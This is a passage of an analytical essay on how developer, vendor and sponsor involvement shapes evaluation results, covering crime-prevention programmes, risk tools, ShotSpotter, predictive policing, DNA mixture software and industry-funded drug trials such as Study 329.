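Project ALERT, which aims to prevent drug use among schoolchildren, provides more support for the fidelity explanation. Teachers delivered it in the original trials, which found less smoking and marijuana use. In the independent trial, hired adults and teenagers delivered it, and the evaluators found no overall effect. The same evaluators later found benefits in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This suggests that delivery matters, though evaluators who check enough subgroups after a disappointing result will sometimes find a benefit by chance.

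A third programme, Triple P, teaches parenting skills and is also a large business. Eisner (2012), in *International Prevention Firms and Conflict of Interest in Evaluation Research*, noted that it was available in 24 countries and had trained more than 60,000 providers. Eisner and Nagin tested the fidelity explanation by comparing parents who had completed all four units of the programme with parents who hadn't been offered it but were similar on 54 characteristics. They found no consistent effect on parenting or children's behaviour, whereas the programme's developers had reported benefits. Poor attendance therefore doesn't explain the disappointing results, although poor teaching still could. Eisner also had a stake in the outcome, having already run an independent trial of Triple P and argued that developers' results were suspect.

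The developer of a nurse home-visiting programme replied that differences in delivery could be at least as important as bias. One review had found effects three times as large in programmes that monitored their own delivery as in those that didn't. Another, of more than 500 studies, found that well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly delivered ones. Differences of that size could explain much of the developers' advantage if their programmes were usually the well-delivered ones. But the better-delivered programmes may also have differed in other ways, such as having more money or more capable staff.

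Sherman and Strang (2009) objected in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. Independent evaluators can be too eager to find failure or treat a weak test as proof that something doesn't work. In the 1970s, evaluators of police patrols in Kansas City found large differences in robbery but concluded that patrols had no effect, because with only 15 patrol areas the results weren't statistically significant. A later trial, on which Sherman worked, covered 110 high-crime locations and reached the opposite conclusion.

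Sherman and Strang also cited their own research as a case in which developers found less benefit than outsiders did. They had helped to design 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims. The average effect on reconvictions was zero in the four Canberra trials that they analysed themselves. In the eight that independent researchers analysed, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, reconvictions fell by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.29).

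This shows that developers don't always report the better results, but it is weaker evidence about bias than it first appears. The trials took place in different countries, and the police in Canberra delivered the conferences less reliably, which could explain the difference in results. Sherman and Strang had also thought of themselves mainly as independent evaluators in Canberra. The independent British result, meanwhile, wasn't entirely free of the developers' influence. After reading a draft of the report, Sherman objected to counting only how many people were reconvicted and recommended also counting how often. His advice may well have been sound, and the evaluator added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials.

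A 2012 meta-analysis of 42 studies of police crime prevention found no link between the evaluator's involvement and the size of the effect. The researchers concluded that this didn't support the cynical view, in which involved evaluators bias the results. It doesn't clearly support the fidelity view either, in which their involvement means the programme is delivered as designed, because under both views effects should be larger when the evaluator is more involved. Police researchers also usually have no product to sell, so the result may not apply to licensed programmes.

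Education offers a closer comparison, because Wolf and colleagues found a gap between developers' and independent studies of the same programme. They used more than 150 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research. Besides unpublished failures, the education magazine Kappan lists two other possible causes: developers may leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests of success. Other education research has repeatedly found larger effects on researchers' own tests than on independent ones, even after allowing for how faithfully schools delivered the programme. A test written for a programme may measure exactly what the programme teaches, so a large effect on it can be real but too narrow to matter much to a school.

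### Independent validation and disclosure since 2013

One response to the authorship effect is to leave designers' studies out of the average. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals, and their main analysis included only independent tests with at least 100 patients. For violent reoffending, the average AUC was 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, and 0.64 for the Static-99. A version of the HCR-20 that uses only its ten historical factors reached 0.72. The 2008 comparison also included the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99. Their figures here are closer to the AUC of 0.67 implied by that comparison's independent studies than to the designers' 0.73, although the patients and outcomes differed.

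Although the studies were independent, Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak analysis. Only one checked calibration, that is, whether the predicted risks matched the actual rates of reoffending. A tool can have a good AUC and still predict twice as much violence as occurs, since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Ogonah and colleagues advised hospitals not to use a tool in decisions about length of stay unless studies show that it identifies most people who go on to be violent. For discharge planning, they wanted evidence that a tool seldom flags people who don't become violent.

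The one study that checked calibration tested FoVOx, a tool that the review's senior author, Seena Fazel, had helped to develop. The review disclosed this interest, so readers can take it into account when weighing its advice to prefer tools with calibration data. None of the 25 earlier studies disclosed such an interest, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 count, so it isn't clear whether disclosure has generally improved. The Society for the Study of Addiction's *Conflict of interest in prevention research* (2019) reported that conflicts of interest had still received little attention in research on prevention programmes. Two recent contributions had argued against studying them, on the grounds that they did no harm to research quality and were too hard to measure.

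### A study that could separate bias from fidelity

None of these studies varied who used the product independently of who analysed the results. For a risk tool, researchers could do this with the records of 1,000 people whose later offending is known but hidden from the assessors. Three groups would score the same people: the designers' own assessors, ordinary assessors, and ordinary assessors trained by the designers. If the designers' assessors predicted reoffending better, skill would be the likely reason, because they couldn't adjust their scores to match outcomes they didn't know. The third group would show whether training can pass on that skill.

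The designers and an independent team would then each analyse all three sets of scores, first by a plan fixed in advance and then however they liked. If the designers reported better accuracy than the independent team from the same scores, the difference would have to come from the analysis. If that difference appeared only when the teams analysed the data freely, this would suggest that fixing the plan in advance can remove it.

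Such a study would need to be larger than most. Samples in the 2013 meta-analysis averaged 366 people. With 1,000 people in each group and the figures in the table above, researchers would have about an 87% chance of detecting a gap between 6.22 and 3.08. That chance should be higher if every assessor scored the same people.

Lilienfeld and Jones recommended that supporters and critics of a tool work together and agree beforehand on which results would count for or against it. They also wanted a public register of studies, though it would offer only partial protection if researchers could add new measures after seeing the data.

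Programmes are harder to study this way because the same person can't receive both a well-delivered and a badly delivered version. Researchers could instead randomly assign sites to deliver the programme with the developer's help, without it, or not at all. An independent team would measure reoffending in the same way at every site. Better results at the sites with the developer's help would support the fidelity explanation and show how much of the benefit an ordinary prison or probation service could expect without that help.

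## Policing and DNA software tested by its vendors

Researchers could measure the authorship effect in violence risk tools because designers and outsiders mostly asked the same question. Vendors of police and forensic software often ask a different question from their critics, so their figures can differ widely even when both sides are honest. A vendor can choose a measure of success on which its product does well, and trade secrecy can prevent others from testing the product against a different one.

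### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. When several microphones pick up a loud bang, software works out where it came from. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording, studies the waveform and decides within about a minute whether to send an alert. The news agency AP described a confidential 19-page guide for these reviewers, whose criteria include whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". SoundThinking says human review makes the system more accurate.

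ShotSpotter's vendor advertises an accuracy of 97% and paid a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the figure. The consultancy's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) put accuracy at 97.69% for 2019 to 2021, when there were about 672,000 alerts. It found that 0.36% of alerts were false, meaning that no gun had been fired.

Both figures depend on complaints from customers. Police can report a suspected false alert or missed shooting to the company, which investigates and decides whether there was an error. Every other alert counts as correct, including those where officers found nothing and drove away. If 9% of alerts were false and police reported 4% of the false ones, the published false-alert rate would be 0.36%.

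To check for this problem, Edgeworth Analytics removed the customers that reported the fewest potential errors, and separately assumed that they had reported errors as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. So a few police forces that report unusually few errors don't explain the result. But the check would miss underreporting by nearly all forces, because it compares the forces that report the least only with those that report slightly more.

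Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) objected that the company had not reported error rates under realistic conditions, and argued that customers' complaints can't replace rigorous testing. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking rejected similar criticisms, including the charge that the audit was unreliable.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. The inspectors counted every homicide as a gun crime, which could raise both percentages. Officers documented stopping someone after 1,056 alerts and recovered at least one gun after 152.

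The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* covered eight months in 2022 and 2023, during which police confirmed between 8% and 20% of gunshot alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they didn't confirm.

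SoundThinking (2024) replied that confirmed shootings were the wrong measure of the system's performance, because police can fail to confirm a real shooting. People who fire guns tend to leave before the police arrive, revolvers don't eject shell casings, casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay in the car, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The New York police agreed that confirmed shootings were a poor measure.

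The company is right that a lack of evidence doesn't prove an alert false. Some critics have ignored this, including New York City Comptroller Brad Lander. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he complained that officers were sent to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His own auditors had found that police judged 5% of alerts unfounded and left 82% unresolved.

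But the company's argument doesn't support the 97% figure either. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking argued that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This assumes that the alerts are correct, which is the point in dispute.

A fairer baseline is 911 calls about gunfire, because officers answering them face the same missing casings and witnesses who don't talk. Pittsburgh's City Controller made this comparison in *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). Police closed 25% of ShotSpotter alerts and 24% of 911 calls about gunfire as unfounded, and wrote reports after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. By this measure, the system is about as reliable as a caller. The controller also classed 63% of alerts as "productive", but police had closed most of those with "no report needed", so that figure is weak evidence of accuracy.

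| Where | What the count includes | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, 2019–2021 | Alerts that police reported as false and the company accepted as false | 0.36% |
| New York, June 2023 | Alerts that police judged unfounded | 5% |
| Pittsburgh | Alerts that police closed as unfounded | 25% |
| New York, June 2023 | Alerts that police did not confirm | 87% |
| Chicago, 2020–2021 | Alerts without recorded evidence of a gun crime | 91% |

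Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the different definitions. If the New York police correctly classified the alerts they could settle, between 13% and 95% of the June 2023 alerts were real gunfire. The records can't narrow that range, but independent listeners might be able to by judging recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks, without knowing which were which. SoundThinking sent the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said were plainly gunfire. Because the company picked them, they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

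The claim that most gunfire goes unreported has a similar weakness. Edgeworth Analytics cited a Brookings Institution figure that 88% of gunshot incidents never reach the police. Brookings counted incidents using ShotSpotter's own data, so a false alert about a firecracker would look like an unreported shooting. In the New York audit, people had called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, but that share overstates how often people report gunfire, because a 911 call was one of the things that could confirm a shooting.

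New York's contract shows how a measure can affect a vendor's incentives. It requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

False alerts count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In January 2022 the system sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, for a score of 102/122, or 84%. Another 78 alerts would have raised it to 180/200, or 90%, even if all of them had been false. There is no evidence that the company sent extra alerts to raise its score, and it failed the Manhattan target in 8 months of 2022. When Lander said the contract gave the company no reason to reduce false alerts, SoundThinking answered that its New York contracts contain performance standards with financial penalties. Both statements can be true, because the penalties apply to missed shootings.

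Claims about speed also depend on which 911 calls are used for comparison. In published New York data, police appeared to reach ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than 911 calls, but those calls included burglaries and robberies. When the auditors compared alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the difference shrank to 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that the true time saved is larger because people hesitate before calling.

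Critics can also choose comparisons that favour their case. Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024, and the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that response times to other urgent calls improved by 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking pointed out that times had also improved by 2 minutes in areas that never had sensors, and that the analysis compared summer with winter. These are good objections, and they mean that removing the sensors could explain at most about 2.2 minutes of the improvement. The company was less careful with a favourable result. Its article credits the system with saving about 85 lives a year in Chicago, but mentions only in an appendix that the researchers put the chance of this at roughly three in four.

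Eric Piza's research on Chicago and Kansas City probably gives the best summary of what ShotSpotter does. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* describes faster detection and police response but no gain in public safety. SoundThinking calls a reduction in gun violence the "wrong expectation" for its product. A city should accept that answer only if it is buying the system for another purpose, such as sending ambulances sooner.

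Cities are still buying gunshot detection technology on limited evidence. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that Phoenix agreed in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on a rival system, FireFLY. Police said an internal evaluation showed that response times fell from 18 minutes to 12. A 2021 university study had offered only "preliminary support" and recommended a more rigorous design.

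### Crime prediction

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold software for directing police patrols. It marked squares on a map, about 150 metres on each side, where it predicted crime during the next shift. The model used mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary temporarily raises the risk of another nearby.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the method in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol. The squares chosen by the algorithm contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police crime analysts. In Los Angeles, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%,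 while patrols that followed the analysts had no statistically significant effect.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a vendor's count of satisfied customers. But the comparison of patrols is less conclusive than it sounds, because a statistically significant result for one map and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the first map worked better.

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, published by the news organisation The Markup in 2023, examined 23,631 predictions that predictive policing software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police.

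The two results are compatible. Suppose a city has 4,000 squares and five burglaries a day, and the software marks 20 squares each day. If each marked square has a 1% chance of a burglary that day, 99% of the software's predictions will be wrong. But its squares will contain 4% of the city's burglaries, compared with 0.5% for squares chosen at random. If an analyst's 20 squares contain 2%, the vendor can truthfully say the software is twice as good as the analyst, though a reporter would also be right that its predictions are nearly always wrong.

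Mohler and colleagues tested whether the software beat an analyst, while The Markup measured how often its predictions came true. A police chief deciding whether to buy the software needs the comparison with an analyst, because the alternative is to send patrols somewhere else. How often predictions come true matters to officers who may treat a marked square as a place where crime is about to happen, and to the people they meet there. The Markup's count doesn't measure how well an analyst or a random choice would have done in Plainfield, so it can't show that the software was worse than either.

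If police prevent a crime because the software predicted it, the prediction will look like a mistake. That is unlikely to explain much in Plainfield, where police told The Markup that they had hardly used the predictions. Random assignment avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer the field trial's method, though independent researchers should have repeated the trial. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking had hired its engineers.

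### DNA mixture software

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. Laboratories examine about 20 locations in the genome where people differ. With one person's DNA, an analyst can usually read the two variants at each location directly. In a mixture, the variants overlap, some may be too faint to detect, and copying the DNA adds false signals.

Programs such as TrueAllele, sold by the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by government forensic scientists in New Zealand and Australia, try many combinations of contributors and give more weight to those that better explain the data. They then calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed divided by the probability if an unknown person did instead.

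Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to the suspect's pair of variants at one location, and 5% of the population has that pair. The ratio there is 0.5/0.05 = 10. The program multiplies the ratios across locations, so 20 locations like this one would give a combined ratio of 1 followed by 20 zeros.

Small differences in modelling also compound across locations. If the sample is poor and the program gives the suspect's pair a probability of 5.5% at each location, the ratio is 1.1 at each and about 6.7 overall, which slightly favours the prosecution. If a second program gives 4.5%, the ratio is 0.9 at each location and 0.12 overall, or about 8 to 1 in the suspect's favour.

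Because nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a real sample, researchers test the software on mixtures of DNA from known people. They check that contributors receive high ratios and non-contributors receive low ones. If a program is well calibrated, a non-contributor should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons.

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that the software's own developers had carried out most such studies. The council considered it appropriate for developers to test their methods, but not enough to establish validity, and it knew of no independent study comparing the programs. It judged the evidence adequate only for some mixtures of DNA from up to three people, in which the person of interest had supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

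STRmix's developers responded with *Internal validation of STRmix* (2018), which pooled data from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. This answered part of the criticism, since the data came from many laboratories and covered harder mixtures. The study was still not independent, because developers helped to write it and the laboratories had already adopted STRmix.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published a draft review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, in 2021. Its scientists concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods, including the software, were. Laboratories had run many validation tests but often published only summaries. The agency objected that readers had to trust the developers and laboratories about the programs' accuracy, though it didn't find the programs inaccurate.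 The agency already tests face recognition programs from many vendors on the same images. A similar trial of DNA programs on the same difficult mixtures would show where the programs disagree.

TrueAllele and STRmix disagreed in the case of Oral Hillary, whom prosecutors in New York State accused of murdering a 12-year-old boy. Cybergenetics used TrueAllele to analyse DNA from under the boy's fingernail and found no statistical support for a match with Hillary. Prosecutors then obtained a STRmix analysis that linked Hillary to the sample. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted.

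The disagreement doesn't show which program was right, and two programs can differ because analysts gave them different settings. But it does show that average performance on known mixtures may not be enough to determine what a faint sample means in a particular case. It also lets prosecutors select results. If they can try a second program after a disappointing result from the first, a jury that hears only the second result will overestimate the strength of the evidence, just as readers do when a developer reports only the best of several runs.

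### Source code in court

A defendant who doubts a DNA program's result may want to examine the program's source code, but vendors usually treat the code as a trade secret. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant named Chubbs access to TrueAllele's code, because the defence had not shown that it needed the code to test the program's reliability.

A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which prosecutors relied on TrueAllele. Cybergenetics argued that validation studies had already established the program's reliability and that outsiders could test it without reading the code. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said that reviewing the roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts examine the code but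 not share it. The judges held that the defence needed a real opportunity to challenge TrueAllele's reliability before the trial court ruled on it, and did not decide that question themselves.

Cybergenetics had a point about testing, since a large trial with known samples can measure how often the program errs on three-person mixtures, which reading the code may not show. But tests can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, and reading the code can reveal that a program doesn't do what its developers have described. This happened with the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner had built and validated. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of its code in 2016, a defence expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations, which the developers had not publicly disclosed.

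Protective orders can address most of a vendor's concern about competitors, a concern AI companies also cite when they limit outside evaluators' access. But an expert who finds a fault under such an order may be unable to tell other defendants, so each may have to ask a court for access to the same code.

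## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Researchers can measure the effect of developer funding more easily in medicine than in policing because most reports of drug trials name the funder. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they have published hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s that compare trial results by who paid.

### The size of the sponsorship effect

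*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing manufacturers' trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials, covering more than 8,000 trials in all. Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 other trials found that the product worked, about 64 in every 100 manufacturers' trials would.

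For harms the risk ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The reviewers also had interests of their own, since they had written some of the papers they combined, and a law firm had hired one of them as an expert witness for people seeking to sue over testosterone supplements.

A 2003 review found an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. If 70% of other trials favour the drug, that odds ratio means that about 90% of manufacturers' trials do, which is a risk ratio of 1.29. The two reviews may therefore have found effects of about the same size, even though the 2003 figure is much larger.

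The gap is wider in what trial authors recommend. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined 370 trials. Trial authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 51% of trials with for-profit funding and 16% of those with nonprofit funding. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, the odds ratio was 5.3, though with a wide interval (2.0 to 14.4).

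The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found an association and six did not.

Careless or dishonest methods don't seem to explain the gap. In the Cochrane review, manufacturers' trials did no worse than others on routine checks of whether treatments were assigned at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and how many patients dropped out. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment. Of the 13 studies in the 2003 review that examined methods, none found that manufacturers' trials were of poorer quality.

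The sponsor's interest must therefore affect results mostly in ways these checks don't cover. A trial can be perfectly randomised and blinded and still compare the drug with a weak rival. Reviewers also checked for missing outcomes and found no difference by funder, but they can only spot a missing outcome if they know what the researchers planned to measure, and they can't check unpublished trials.

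### Comparators, doses, patients and outcomes

A sponsor can first influence a trial's result by choosing what to compare the drug with. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics for schizophrenia with one another. About 90% of the company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug. The three drugs in the title can't each be better than the next in a circle, so either some of the results were wrong or the trials tested different things, for example by using different doses.

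Many sponsors avoid testing their drugs against competitors' drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. Even among 182 company-funded trials that compared active treatments in a 2015 analysis, only three had truly opposed sponsors. Company-funded trials in that analysis were also more often designed to show that a drug is about as good as its rival, or not much worse, so a drug could succeed without being an improvement.

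The rival drug's dose also matters, because too low a dose won't work well and too high a dose will cause more side effects. In Study 329, a trial in teenagers, SmithKline Beecham compared its antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) report that the teenagers on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day. The average was 140 mg in six earlier trials that the company had submitted to get paroxetine approved for adults. By the company's count, 32% of the teenagers on imipramine left the trial because of side effects or other medical problems, compared with 12% of those on paroxetine. The high imipramine dose makes paroxetine look better by comparison, though nothing shows that the company chose it for that reason.

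A treatment can also fail a trial because researchers tested it on the wrong patients. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. A 1996 meta-analysis without company sponsorship found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't claim it worked for such patients. Both findings could be correct, but a headline saying the herb doesn't work would help Pfizer and claim more than the trial showed. The Pfizer-backed researchers also criticized the earlier trials, including for giving inadequate doses of the antidepressants used for comparison.

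Sponsors also choose what to measure. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as cholesterol, that stands in for something patients care about more, such as heart attacks. A drug may improve the surrogate without making anyone live longer or feel better. A 2017 study found that for-profit trials had more favourable results, mainly because of drug trials that used surrogate outcomes.

A company can also change which outcome counts as the main one after the trial has begun. Vedula and colleagues (2009) compared published articles on trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that its manufacturer promoted for other uses, with the company's internal documents. In 8 of the 12 published trials, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the trial's protocol, or written plan.

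### Study 329 analysed twice

Analysts can reach opposite conclusions even when the design and data are settled, as they did with Study 329. The trial enrolled 275 teenagers with major depression at 12 centres and treated them for eight weeks. Keller and colleagues reported the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective. In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial following the original protocol and concluded that the drug was neither.

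The protocol specified two main outcomes. The first was the change in score on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was well short of the 4 points the protocol defined as clinically meaningful, and chance could easily explain it. The second was the share of patients who improved substantially, which was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo. Chance could explain this difference too. None of the protocol's secondary outcomes showed a significant benefit either.

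These figures matched those in the company's own internal report, so the dispute over benefit was about which outcomes should count. The only outcomes the article reported as significant were four that weren't in the protocol. According to the company's report, staff had added them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which treatment. That timing would make the additions more defensible, since nobody could yet have known which outcomes favoured paroxetine. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for documents to confirm it and received none.

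The two analyses differed more on harm. The table shows how many patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour or injured themselves, by each count.

| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

If paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour, a gap as wide as the one in the article would arise by chance about 20% of the time, and a gap as wide as the one in the reanalysis about 2% of the time. Le Noury and colleagues didn't run such tests because they knew of no valid way to interpret them for harms. Their count included cases from the period when patients were coming off the drug, and they accepted that others might classify three of the cases differently.

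The company had mostly recorded these events under the term "emotional lability", which a reader might take to mean moodiness. The article also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, both common on placebo. It reported 115 of these "nervous system" events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, about four times as many.

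The people who reanalysed the trial weren't neutral either. One of them, Jon Jureidini, had spent years trying to get the original article retracted. They also read only 93 of the 275 patient files, because the company, by then called GlaxoSmithKline, made the 77,000 pages available only through a slow remote system. But readers don't have to trust them to accept their conclusion about benefit, since the company's own numbers support it. GlaxoSmithKline maintained that the original article reflected the investigators' "honestly-held views" and wasn't misleading.

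The article has been hard to correct. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for teenagers, along with allegations that it had helped prepare and publish a misleading article. The journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, after other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought a retraction. The journal's review was still open the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

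Researchers rarely reanalyze clinical trials. *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (Retraction Watch, 2015) cites a review that found only 37 published reanalyses, five of them by people unconnected with the original report. About a third of the 37 reached a different interpretation. Researchers probably pick trials they already doubt, so the share for trials in general could be lower.

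### Publication and conclusions

GlaxoSmithKline ran at least five trials of paroxetine in children and teenagers but published only one, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The others found no benefit and suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour. When researchers added unpublished trials to the published ones for similar antidepressants in children, the risks appeared to outweigh the benefits for every drug they examined except fluoxetine. But the psychologist Martin Plöderl argues in *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials* that the accumulated trials now show fluoxetine to be clinically equivalent to a placebo in young people. He discusses sponsorship bias as one possible reason it once looked better.

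In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues searched the journals for each of 74 trials of antidepressants for adults that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

| The agency's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
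| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The agency had judged only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the agency's data did. Each drug still beat a placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

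An unpublished trial is not necessarily a sign of concealment. At one research centre covered by the 2003 review, 65% of company-funded studies were published, compared with 90.5% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health, but the researchers saw no sign that the companies were more inclined to publish significant results. Turner and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they knew what the unpublished trials had found.

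Readers could not have discovered the problem from the article alone in the 11 trials that journals presented as positive against the agency's judgement. In other cases, they can find bias by comparing an article's conclusion with its results. Als-Nielsen and colleagues adjusted for how well each drug had worked and how much harm it had caused, and articles on trials with for-profit funding were still more likely to recommend the drug. The Cochrane review also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in manufacturers' trials (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Readers can easily avoid this bias by ignoring the conclusion and reading the results, but that doesn't help with a weak comparator or an unpublished trial.

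### The same drugs under different sponsors

Manufacturers may test different drugs than other funders do, or test them against different rivals, which weakens most comparisons of their trials with others. Oostrom dealt with this by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

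The method is easiest to follow when the comparison is a placebo. In trials where paroxetine's manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the shares were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The estimated sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 points. Comparing the advantages instead of the response rates on paroxetine allows for the possibility that some trials enrolled patients who were more likely to recover.

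Oostrom applied the same reasoning to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective against the same competitor when its manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of a treatment over the placebo or the least effective drug in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to appear the most effective in its trial. The average likelihood across all treatments was 39%.

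Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. Early results may be better by luck, since drugs with unlucky early results don't reach the market. Adjusting for this reduced the effect only to 0.14. For antipsychotics alone, the effect wasn't distinguishable from zero, which doesn't support the pattern Heres and colleagues described, though antipsychotics made up only about a quarter of the data.

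The effect was 0.25 when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with one another, and 0.16 when the comparison included trials without a company sponsor. This difference would be expected if financial interest influenced the results. When Wyeth and Eli Lilly each pay for trials of the same two drugs, they benefit from opposite results, whereas a government funder has no particular reason to favour either.

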